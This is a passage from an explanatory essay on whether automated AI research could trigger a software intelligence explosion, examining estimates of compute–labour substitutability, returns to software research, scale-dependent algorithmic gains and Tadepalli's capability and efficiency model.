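Davidson gives reasons to doubt the figure of 0.7. In studies of this kind, the ratio of labour to capital usually changes by only a factor of two or so, while takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. He adds that economists chose the CES function mainly because its mathematics is convenient, and have never tested it over such a range. These are good reasons not to trust the 0.7, but they don't favour a higher value, because the true curve could also flatten sooner than the CES function does.

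Most estimates of σ measure what happens within a year or so, and longer studies tend to find higher values. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because businesses need time to reorganise. A factory that suddenly doubles its workers without adding machines can't use them well at first, but eventually it finds ways of working that suit the new mix. In Jones's account σ is one in the long run, and Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could complete such a reorganisation in days or weeks. However, if they had to run experiments to find out which new ways of working were better, limited compute would slow the reorganisation too.

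Manufacturing studies also count workers without allowing for workers who become smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Even without extra compute or superhuman ability, that is slightly above the ceiling of 5.7 that Davidson calculates for ρ = −0.4. If the guess is right, either labour and compute substitute for each other more easily in AI research than in manufacturing, or compute has a weight below 0.5. But the survey was small and asked about a hypothetical company.

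### Can research use less compute?

Davidson also argues that research depends on experiments, and that these can come to need less compute. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given capability with the same compute. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles both the AI labour and the number of experiments, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. Under this assumption, complementarity no longer prevents acceleration, which only requires λ to be greater than β.

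The assumption fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Better algorithms reduce the compute that small tests need, but they also let the company train a more capable model with the same compute, and the company then wants tests that show what works for that model. If a useful test always takes 1% of the compute of the full training run, better algorithms don't let the company run more tests. The limited data available suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible in this case, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, but nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way.

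Davidson replies that such near-frontier experiments can't be essential, because the world can run fewer of them than it could ten years ago and progress hasn't slowed. The number has fallen because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. In the discussion under *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, another posting of the same essay, one reader objected that the number an individual company can run might not have fallen. A company that spends a hundred times as much on each model can still use half of its training compute for 500 experiments at a thousandth of full scale.

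Davidson thought that the largest training runs had taken up a growing share of each company's compute, though he wasn't confident. Denain and Wu's figures do little to support this. If final training took up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, the company could run many experiments near full scale.

Evidence on past discoveries supports Epoch AI's side. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team describes the team's review of past algorithmic advances and some small tests. The team found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and couldn't simply be scaled up from smaller versions. But researchers made those advances while compute was growing quickly, so they had little reason to look for methods that needed less of it.

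Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might get better at this. Whitfill and Wu show that better prediction gives lasting help only if it keeps improving. If experiments at a thousandth of full scale were as informative as full-scale ones, a company could run a thousand times as many useful experiments, a large but one-time gain. If labour and compute are complements, the number of experiments would still limit progress unless AI kept finding ways to learn from ever smaller ones.

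Davidson argues more broadly that companies need only one way around the bottleneck. They might get far with better experimental design, software built around existing models or AI that generates its own training data. In the CES model, the scarcest input limits research, but a company with several independent ways to improve AI can choose the one that needs the least compute. This is plausible, but to sustain the acceleration, the chosen approach has to yield a lot of progress, and its easiest gains will run out too.

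### How high is the ceiling?

Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman labour would speed up software progress by less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. Superhuman researchers could optimise every part of the software, design much better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing machine factory. He therefore concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0.

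The conclusion depends on treating the formula's output as the pace of progress. If λ is 0.6, a thirtyfold maximum pace corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, so the same judgement would imply a ρ even closer to zero. Davidson bases this judgement on his thinking and his conversations with AI researchers, and he says a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

Another commenter on the essay tested the CES function against history. Over 13 years, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and labour by only three or four. If compute and labour were strong complements, labour should have become the bottleneck, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper. Neither seems to have happened. Davidson found this compelling and concluded that ρ must be above −0.2 in the simple version of the model. The evidence is weaker if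 the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which hasn't grown by orders of magnitude.

The commenter also imagined an AI company whose researchers think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's and whose best researchers are only as good as OpenAI's median employee. If this company would progress ten times more slowly, it would be a strange coincidence if the gains from better researchers stopped just above the level of today's staff. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against a bottleneck from near-frontier experiments. A defender of the bottleneck would have to say that the slow company has no use for more compute because its researchers can't keep up with the experiments its existing compute allows. Davidson doubted that, because even slow researchers could have computers search automatically through many designs.

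In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, an earlier Forethought report, Davidson and Daniel Eth named fixed compute for experiments as one of two major obstacles to such an explosion. Davidson says the report assumed a ρ of zero, the Cobb-Douglas case, which he now thinks is probably a bit too high. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware. If ρ is −0.2, research effort is already only a third of its Cobb-Douglas value by the time AI labour has grown a thousandfold, so the bottleneck matters sooner than Davidson expects. He thinks it will make little difference until AI labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude.

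### Whitfill and Wu's estimate

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI companies directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations of one company in one year. Their method relies on the cost-minimising company described earlier, for which

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If chips get so cheap that a researcher's wage buys ten times as much compute as before, a company's response depends on σ. If σ is one, the company gives each researcher ten times as much compute and divides its budget the same way. If σ is 0.5, it gives each researcher about three times as much and spends a smaller share of its budget on compute. If σ is two, it gives each researcher a hundred times as much. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimate σ by comparing changes in compute per employee with changes in relative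 prices, with a separate constant for each company.

The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour appear to be strong substitutes. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it.

They then replace compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, measured as research compute divided by training compute. This adds training compute to the regression as a control. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

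Labour's share of spending fell over the period, and the two results depend on opposite interpretations of that fall. A unit of compute got cheaper, so companies that spent more of their budget on compute seem to have been using it in place of labour. But a near-frontier experiment got more expensive because training runs grew so quickly, and companies that still spent more of their budget on such experiments seem to have been unable to do without them.

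Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The simple version has better data, but controlling for training compute changed the estimate enormously, which shouldn't have happened if that version were right.

The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on how OpenAI divided its spending between research and training in 2024, and from this they assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that OpenAI's experiment compute could have been up to nine times as large as its final training compute that year. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates of σ would be unaffected, but if that factor changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

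The assumption makes the near-zero result especially unreliable. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Once the regression controls for training compute, relative prices can explain only headcount. The estimate therefore mostly shows that companies didn't employ fewer people when labour was expensive relative to compute. The headcount figures are also rough, since they include operations and product staff. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong.

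The wage data are also uneven. Financial statements cover DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI for its first few years. Whitfill and Wu filled most of the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They also had to guess which chips each company was using in each year.

They repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gave estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49 and −0.77. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the simple version gave 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Because that estimate is below one, compute and labour would be weak complements, and research effort could not exceed about 300 times its starting level with equal weights. The finding that compute and labour are substitutes therefore depends on how one measures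 the price of compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write a year later, calls the findings inconclusive. The findings don't justify choosing 2.58, zero or any particular value in between, but they show that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

### Measuring σ with experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, though less so if companies varied AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

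The managers' answers would help to estimate α and λ, but would probably be little help with σ, because a wide range of values for σ imply similar gains from doubling labour. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.41 under Cobb-Douglas, 1.40 when ρ is −0.2, 1.38 with the manufacturing estimate of σ, and 1.47 with Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58. The answers could clearly reveal only a σ close to zero, because doubling labour would then achieve almost nothing. A hundredfold increase in labour would distinguish the cases much better, multiplying research effort by ten under Cobb-Douglas and by six when ρ is −0.2, but managers would be guessing about a situation far outside their experience.

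## Estimating the returns to software research

Unlike the elasticity of substitution, the returns to software research (r) describe a process with many past examples. Researchers have spent years improving chess programs, image recognition and language models, and outsiders can roughly measure how fast the software improved. Modellers estimate r by comparing that improvement with the research effort behind it. Their estimates range from below one to about four, and much of the disagreement comes from how they treat compute.

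### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual method assumes that software efficiency and research effort both grow at constant rates. The law of motion then implies that r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The easiest way to calculate r is to count doublings. If software efficiency quadruples in a year while research effort doubles, software has doubled twice and effort once, so r is two. Dividing the yearly multiples is a mistake. Four divided by two also gives two, but the same trend over two years would give 16 divided by 4, or four, although nothing about the research has changed.

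### Estimates for different kinds of software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this growth ratio with more careful statistical estimates for five kinds of software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) adds a rough figure for algorithms in general and a guess for AI as a whole, shown in the last two rows of the table.

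| Software | What improved | Measure of research | Growth ratio | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program (Stockfish) | Compute needed for a given playing strength | Tests run per day | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Compute needed for training | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| AI that plays Atari games | Practice needed for training | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
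| SAT solvers | Speed on the same hardware | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Speed on the same hardware | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Algorithms in general | Speed on the same hardware | Programming jobs and computer science degrees | About 4 | – | – |
| AI software | Efficiency and capability | AI researchers | – | 1 to 4 | – |

Chess has by far the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, publish how much stronger each version is and how many tests they run on proposed changes each day. Erdil and colleagues converted the gains in strength into compute saved, which gave them 255 measurements of software efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They estimated λ and β directly, using a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a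 small neural network. λ was about 0.39 and β about 0.48, so r is 0.83. The interval in the table comes from the standard error of 0.15. Testing grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, so the growth ratio is 2.4, almost three times the better estimate of r.

The growth ratio is wrong here because not all of the progress came from growth in research. If the developers had run the same number of tests every day, they would still have improved Stockfish, and the ratio would have been infinite. With the fitted exponents, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, so it was still far from its steady path. Under the law of motion, the gap between the current doubling time and the steady one closes at a rate of λ times the growth rate of research. For Stockfish that rate is about 9% a year, so a decade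 wasn't long enough to close the gap.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess estimate more weight than the others and treats it as weak evidence against acceleration. The evidence is weak partly because an r slightly above one would also fit the data. The developers may also run more tests when they see promising ideas, in which case progress partly causes testing. And because tests use compute, 0.83 measures the return to experiments at least as much as the return to thinking. A company with fixed compute couldn't double its experiments just by running more AI researchers.

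Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of the next four rows of the table. They started by giving r a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, then used the single observation to narrow that range. Each of the four medians lies between its row's growth ratio and one, which was the middle of the starting range.

Only the estimate for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, has an interval entirely above one, but its data are poor. An earlier study had found that better algorithms improved these programs at least as much as better hardware did. Since hardware speed doubles every two years as a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues assumed that the efficiency of the algorithms did too.

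Image recognition is the closest of these fields to modern AI, but the result depends on who counts as a researcher. Erdil and colleagues counted people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. That group was small in 2012, and the growth ratio implies it nearly doubled every year. Counting everyone in computer vision would probably give slower growth in the number of researchers and a higher r. If the number of researchers had doubled half as often, the growth ratio would be 2.9. The data also measure how much compute a company needs to train a model, which isn't the same as how many AI researchers it can run.

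For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They put little trust in the result. In the study they used, nearly half of the types of algorithm had barely improved.

To turn these figures into an estimate for AI, Eth and Davidson made adjustments much like Davidson and Houlden's. They allowed up to a doubling of r for fine-tuning and faster thinking, and perhaps another doubling for new abilities, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. For a company whose hardware stops growing, they used their judgement and halved both ends of the range to get 0.5 to 2, which put the lower end well below one.

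### Separating compute from labour

A modeller can also calculate the correction for compute from historical growth rates. In the years up to about the start of 2025, the software efficiency of language models grew roughly 3.5-fold a year, the compute available for research fourfold, and research labour 1.6-fold. The labour figure assumes that the quality-adjusted workforce doubled each year but that some of the work overlapped, so twice as many people achieved only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as much.

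1. In doublings per year, software grew by 1.81, compute by 2 and labour by 0.68. If labour deserves all the credit for progress, r is 1.81/0.68, or 2.7. This is far above the threshold of one, so progress would accelerate.
2. If compute and labour combine in a Cobb-Douglas function and compute has a weight (α) of 0.4, research effort grew by 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.68, or 1.21 doublings a year. The return to all inputs together is then 1.81/1.21, or 1.5.
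3. After full automation with fixed compute, only labour grows. Each doubling of labour adds 0.6 of a doubling to research effort, so the return to labour alone is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9. Progress slows down.

The growth rates are the same in all three steps, and only the treatment of compute has changed. Compute lowers the result twice, because its growth explains part of the progress in the past and because that growth stops in the scenario. In general,

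return to labour alone = (1 − α) × growth of S ÷ [α × growth of compute + (1 − α) × growth of labour]

The weight of 0.4 comes from a guess that AI researchers with a tenth of their compute would make progress about 2.5 times more slowly. The result is sensitive to this guess.

| Weight of compute (α) | Return to all inputs | Return to labour alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
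| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.67 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Progress accelerates if the weight is below about 0.36. The bottom row matches the spending data, in which salaries make up a third of the cost of training AI models. If compute and labour are complements, labour also becomes less useful as it grows, so the values in the last column apply only at the start.

The growth ratio is more reliable here than it was for chess, because research effort grew about 2.3-fold a year, much faster than testing on Stockfish did. Even with λ at 0.6, the gap between the actual and the steady doubling time would shrink by about 40% a year, so the industry should have been fairly near its steady path.

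A bigger problem is that the calculation treats a doubling of software efficiency as a doubling of useful AI labour. If better software only let the company run twice as many copies, their work would overlap, as the work of the human staff did, and the return to labour alone would fall from 0.9 to about 0.6. But more efficient training also makes AI smarter, and Davidson and Houlden assumed that one doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of AI researchers. With both changes, the return is about 1.25, so progress accelerates. That return is close to their median of 1.2, which they estimated from data on image recognition.

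So the sign of the answer depends on two numbers that nobody has measured well, the weight of compute and the value of smarter AI. The correction for compute is still necessary, because dividing software progress by the growth in researchers gives an estimate for a world in which compute keeps growing.

### How fast does software improve?

Estimates of software progress vary even more. With the same growth in inputs and a weight of 0.4 on compute, the break-even rate is almost exactly fourfold a year, well within the range of published estimates.

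| Yearly software progress | Return to all inputs | Return to labour alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 16-fold | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Epoch AI has collected the main estimates of yearly software progress in language models. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated threefold progress a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated threefold in 2025. That year, Ho and colleagues got sixfold from their main method, with intervals for different model families ranging from twofold to 50-fold, and 10-fold and 20-fold from two other methods. Aaron Scher got a median of 16-fold, and his overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. Weighting some capability levels more than others raises the result from Scher's data to nearly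 60-fold.

Most of these researchers used one of two methods, or a mixture of both. The first is to pick a level of capability, list the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and draw a line through them. Each line often has only a handful of models on it, so the results can be absurd. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, software would become more than 200 million times as efficient in a year.

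The second method fits an equation that relates capability to compute and time. This makes better use of the data, but the result depends on the equation. One paper in Epoch AI's collection assumed that every company has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result badly in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

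Another problem with the largest figures is that Scher estimated catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls once some company has reached it. Later companies can learn from the first model's outputs, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger language model and needed only 3% of its training compute. The leading company can't save compute this way because there is no better model for it to learn from. A takeoff model depends on how much the leader gains from new software, so putting sixteenfold or sixtyfold into the growth ratio would probably overstate r.

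The lower figures are also incomplete. The threefold estimate from 2024 covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Companies now get much of their progress from post-training, in which they teach the model to reason and carry out tasks. Epoch AI cites an analysis which found that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved. But companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

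Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, which includes post-training, would put the return to labour alone at 1.7. Epoch AI expects a correction from threefold to tenfold to raise r several-fold, but in this calculation r only about doubles, because it is calculated from doublings and a tenfold gain contains 2.1 times as many as a threefold gain. Even that increase may be too large. If software progress has recently sped up, as Epoch AI thinks possible, a modeller has to divide the new rate by the recent growth in research, and companies may also have been hiring and buying chips faster.

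Better training data raise a similar problem. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 used compute about a million times as efficiently as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds it hard to explain such a large difference by the models' design, and thinks much of the progress came from better data. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, a supplier, had more than a billion dollars in revenue. A growth ratio that counts only researchers and chips as inputs wrongly attributes the suppliers' contribution to them.

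### Gains that appear only at large scale

Bigger training runs may explain some of the measured software progress. For example, experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that the Transformer's advantage over an older design grew with scale. Epoch AI reports that, if the trend continued up to 10²³ FLOP, moving from the older design to a modern Transformer would bring a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain came from the Transformer itself and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other innovations Gundlach's team examined contributed little, and their value didn't depend on scale.

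A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could lower r. In the experiments, a thirtyfold increase in compute multiplied the Transformer's advantage by about four, so the advantage grew roughly as compute to the power 0.42. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the advantage grows 1.8-fold a year, or 0.83 doublings, without any new discoveries. Subtracting this from the historical 1.81 doublings a year leaves 0.97. The return to all inputs then falls from 1.5 to 0.8, and the return to labour alone from 0.9 to about 0.5. If software progress were instead tenfold a year, the return to labour alone would fall from 1.7 to 1.2.

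This correction is separate from the one for experiments. The weight of 0.4 reflects how much compute helps researchers find new ideas, while this correction accounts for compute making earlier ideas more valuable. Epoch AI notes that existing models of a software intelligence explosion leave out this second effect, an omission that makes research seem more productive than it was.

However, the experiments are weak evidence for such a large correction. Gundlach and colleagues had little compute and ran no experiments above 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates the trend over five orders of magnitude. Their results imply an average gain of 2.2-fold a year, well below most other estimates, so they can't account for all of the measured progress. They also didn't test post-training, and their figure for the gains from better data comes from other work. The correction matters most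 for estimates that start before 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and less for the past year or so, when AI improved a lot although training compute grew little.

The University of Chicago team that reviewed past algorithmic advances also asked which of them work on small models, and Henry Josephson described the results for Epoch AI. The team called an advance compute-independent if it already helps small models, and compute-dependent if it helps only large ones. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in use. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, seemed to be of little use when researchers introduced it in 2019, because small models weren't short of memory, but it became important as models grew.

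The team then added several advances to a model with 165 million parameters, about a tenth the size of the full GPT-2, and measured how much compute each one saved. Three compute-independent advances together gave a roughly 3.5-fold gain. Josephson compares this with 10-fold to 50-fold for the Transformer at large scale, and estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

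That percentage understates the contribution of small-scale research to r, because r counts doublings. The 3.5-fold gain from compute-independent advances is 1.8 doublings, and the 10-fold to 50-fold gains from compute-dependent advances are 3.3 to 5.6 doublings. If these were the only advances, the compute-independent ones would account for a quarter to a third of all doublings. A company that could work only with small models might then have an r about that fraction of the historical one.

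A leading company with fixed compute is in a better position because it keeps the scale it has already reached. If it has 10²⁶ FLOP, it can still discover and use advances that need that much. DeepSeek-V3 is an example of how much such advances can achieve. Its final training run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson attributes DeepSeek-V3's strong performance to better algorithms, and the most important of these work best at large scale. DeepSeek had enough compute to use them, though far less than its American competitors.

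A company with fixed compute can't reach new scales, so it loses the new easy improvements that come with them. Davidson and Houlden adjusted their r to account for this. The Chicago results are consistent with that adjustment but don't test it, because the team ran its experiments at only one small scale and otherwise relied on published work.

In reply to Davidson's argument about near-frontier experiments, Josephson says that leading companies now call an experiment small if it uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more compute than researchers had a few years ago. Experiments of this size may be enough to show which advances will work at full scale. If he is right, a company needs a lot of compute but not many full-scale experiments. A large cut in compute would then harm research more than a freeze, because researchers would also lose the ability to run experiments at scales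 they were already using.

The strongest reason to think r could stay high without more compute is that these studies tested so little of what companies now do. Josephson's team left out post-training, better data and methods that let a model think for longer. For example, a company might make rapid progress by building better practice tasks for its AI, without training larger models. Epoch AI considers this possible but suspects that improvements that need no extra scale are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found more of them. On balance, its essay judges a software intelligence explosion less likely than its author previously thought. It still puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%, within Davidson's range of 10–40% for a similar event.

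### Measurements that would narrow the range

Epoch AI suggests repeating the scale experiments with larger training runs. In these experiments, called ablations, researchers remove one innovation from a modern training method and measure how much more compute they need for the same result. If the Transformer's advantage stopped growing somewhere above 10¹⁸ FLOP, most of the correction for scale would disappear, and the return to all inputs in the example would go back to about 1.5. Ablations of data quality and post-training would show whether the gains from these also depend on scale.

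Epoch AI also suggests observing what happens to software progress when researchers are short of compute. This would test the guess behind the weight of 0.4. If a team with a tenth of its usual compute worked half as fast, the weight would be 0.3 and the return to labour alone would be about 1.2. If the team worked a third as fast, the weight would be 0.48 and the return about 0.7. A fairly small difference in the result would therefore determine whether the example ends in acceleration or slowdown.

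AI companies already have much of the other information needed for a better estimate, including their headcount, experiment compute and the efficiency of successive models. Forethought proposes that they measure their software progress continuously and disclose it to trusted outsiders. With several years of such data, a modeller could estimate λ and β directly, as Erdil and colleagues did for Stockfish. It would help if compute and headcount grew unevenly, because when everything grows at a steady rate, a modeller can't tell which input caused the progress.

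## When AI can do only part of the research

The returns to software research (r) determine whether progress accelerates once AI does all the research. Until then, people and AI share the work, and a model that adds their research effort into a single total can be misleading, because enough weak researchers can then replace any strong one.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI points out that if only total research effort matters, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

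The same problem arises when modellers count smarter AI as more copies of the same AI. Alan Chan and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this requires the questionable assumption that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency. If no number of mediocre researchers can match a genius, modellers who assume this undervalue smarter AI.

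### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's October 2026 model divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute, the computation a company uses to run trained models. Efficiency multiplied by inference compute gives the supply of AI labour (X), measured in human researchers.

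People can do every task, but AI can't do the human-only share (H). The tasks are complements, so doing more of one doesn't make up for neglecting another. As long as AI labour is plentiful, people leave the automated tasks to AI, and a staff of L human researchers achieves a research effort of

R = [(1 − H)^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + H^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is the same CES function, but the weights shift from people to AI as the human-only share shrinks. The elasticity of substitution (σ) now measures how easily one research task replaces another. If AI labour is too scarce to cover the automated tasks, people help with them, and research effort is L + X.

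The table shows research effort as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve alone. It uses a σ of 0.61, which Tadepalli takes from the GATE model.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, extra AI labour soon stops helping because people still have to do the other half. When AI labour is only ten times human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% achieves nothing because the company doesn't have enough AI labour to cover the additional tasks.

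A tenfold cut in inference compute moves a company one column to the left. For a company with a thousand times as much AI labour as human labour, the cut reduces research effort by 6% if AI can do half of the tasks, by two thirds if it can do 90%, and by almost 90% if it can do 99%. So losing AI labour matters more as AI takes over more of the research. The company would also run fewer experiments, which would slow it down at every stage, but the model doesn't include this effect.

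### The two conditions

Tadepalli uses the usual law of motion, with a general level of AI technology (A) in place of software efficiency. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the human-only share shrinks by μ%. Inference compute and the human staff stay fixed.

Two things limit research effort. It can't exceed the total supply of labour, which in the long run grows as fast as efficiency. It also can't exceed what the company would achieve with unlimited AI labour, which is L / H^(1/(1−σ)). With σ at 0.61, this ceiling rises almost sixfold each time the human-only share halves. In the long run, research effort grows at the slower of these two rates. Putting that rate into the law of motion gives two conditions for a software intelligence explosion:

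- Efficiency returns, λη/β, must be greater than one.
- Capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β), must be greater than one.

Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles.

If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, AI does the tasks it can do ever faster while the company waits for people to do the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect, a term for the tendency of slow-growing industries to take up a growing share of an economy. If capability improves quickly but efficiency doesn't, the company spreads a fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they add AI researchers when the number of chips is fixed.

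In Tadepalli's model, AI never quite automates all the research, but an explosion is possible if the share that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. Forethought's analysis instead starts when AI can do all the research. A practical advantage of Tadepalli's model is that people can already try to measure the speed of automation.

These conditions describe the long run, but a takeoff between two milestones might end sooner. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text, per day. AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of roughly 20 million researchers. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's AI. Leading companies have only thousands of human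 researchers, so better capability alone could multiply research labour about a thousandfold before AI labour ran short, even if efficiency improved too slowly for an explosion.

### Estimating efficiency returns

As with r, a modeller can estimate efficiency returns by dividing one growth rate by another. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, a natural log of 0.92, and research inputs about 2.4-fold, a natural log of 0.86. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, just above the threshold.

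The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The last column of the table shows the efficiency returns that each estimate would give on its own.

| Evidence | Log points a year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run open models at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to pre-train language models to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
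| Compute needed to train image-recognition models | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Pre-training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Only the top row concerns inference, which determines the supply of AI labour. Its value is based on the falling prices of a few open models between April 2024 and November 2025, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Tadepalli also includes the other three rows because each covers about a decade. The bottom row's value is far lower than the others, and without it the efficiency returns would be about 1.26.

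The 0.86 figure counts only growth in staff at leading AI companies since late 2022, so the efficiency returns still need the correction for experiment compute. Tadepalli's alternative figure of 1.15 log points includes experiment compute and would lower the efficiency returns to 0.8, below the threshold. The return to AI labour alone would be even lower.

### From time horizons to capability

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own research work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

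To convert time horizons into capability, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He also assumes that task lengths have a Pareto tail, so the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). He estimates k at 1.31, which means that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

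The calculation has four steps:

1. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.93 log points a year. About 46% of that growth came from software and the rest from more training compute, which the scenario holds fixed.
2. The human-only share therefore shrinks by 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or 1.16 log points a year. Software progress alone automates about 69% of the remaining work each year.
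3. Dividing by 1 − σ, or 0.39, gives the growth of the ceiling on research effort, about 2.97 log points a year.
4. Dividing by the 0.86 for research inputs gives capability returns of 3.45.

Each doubling of cumulative research input would therefore shrink the human-only share by a factor of 2.5 and raise the ceiling about elevenfold.

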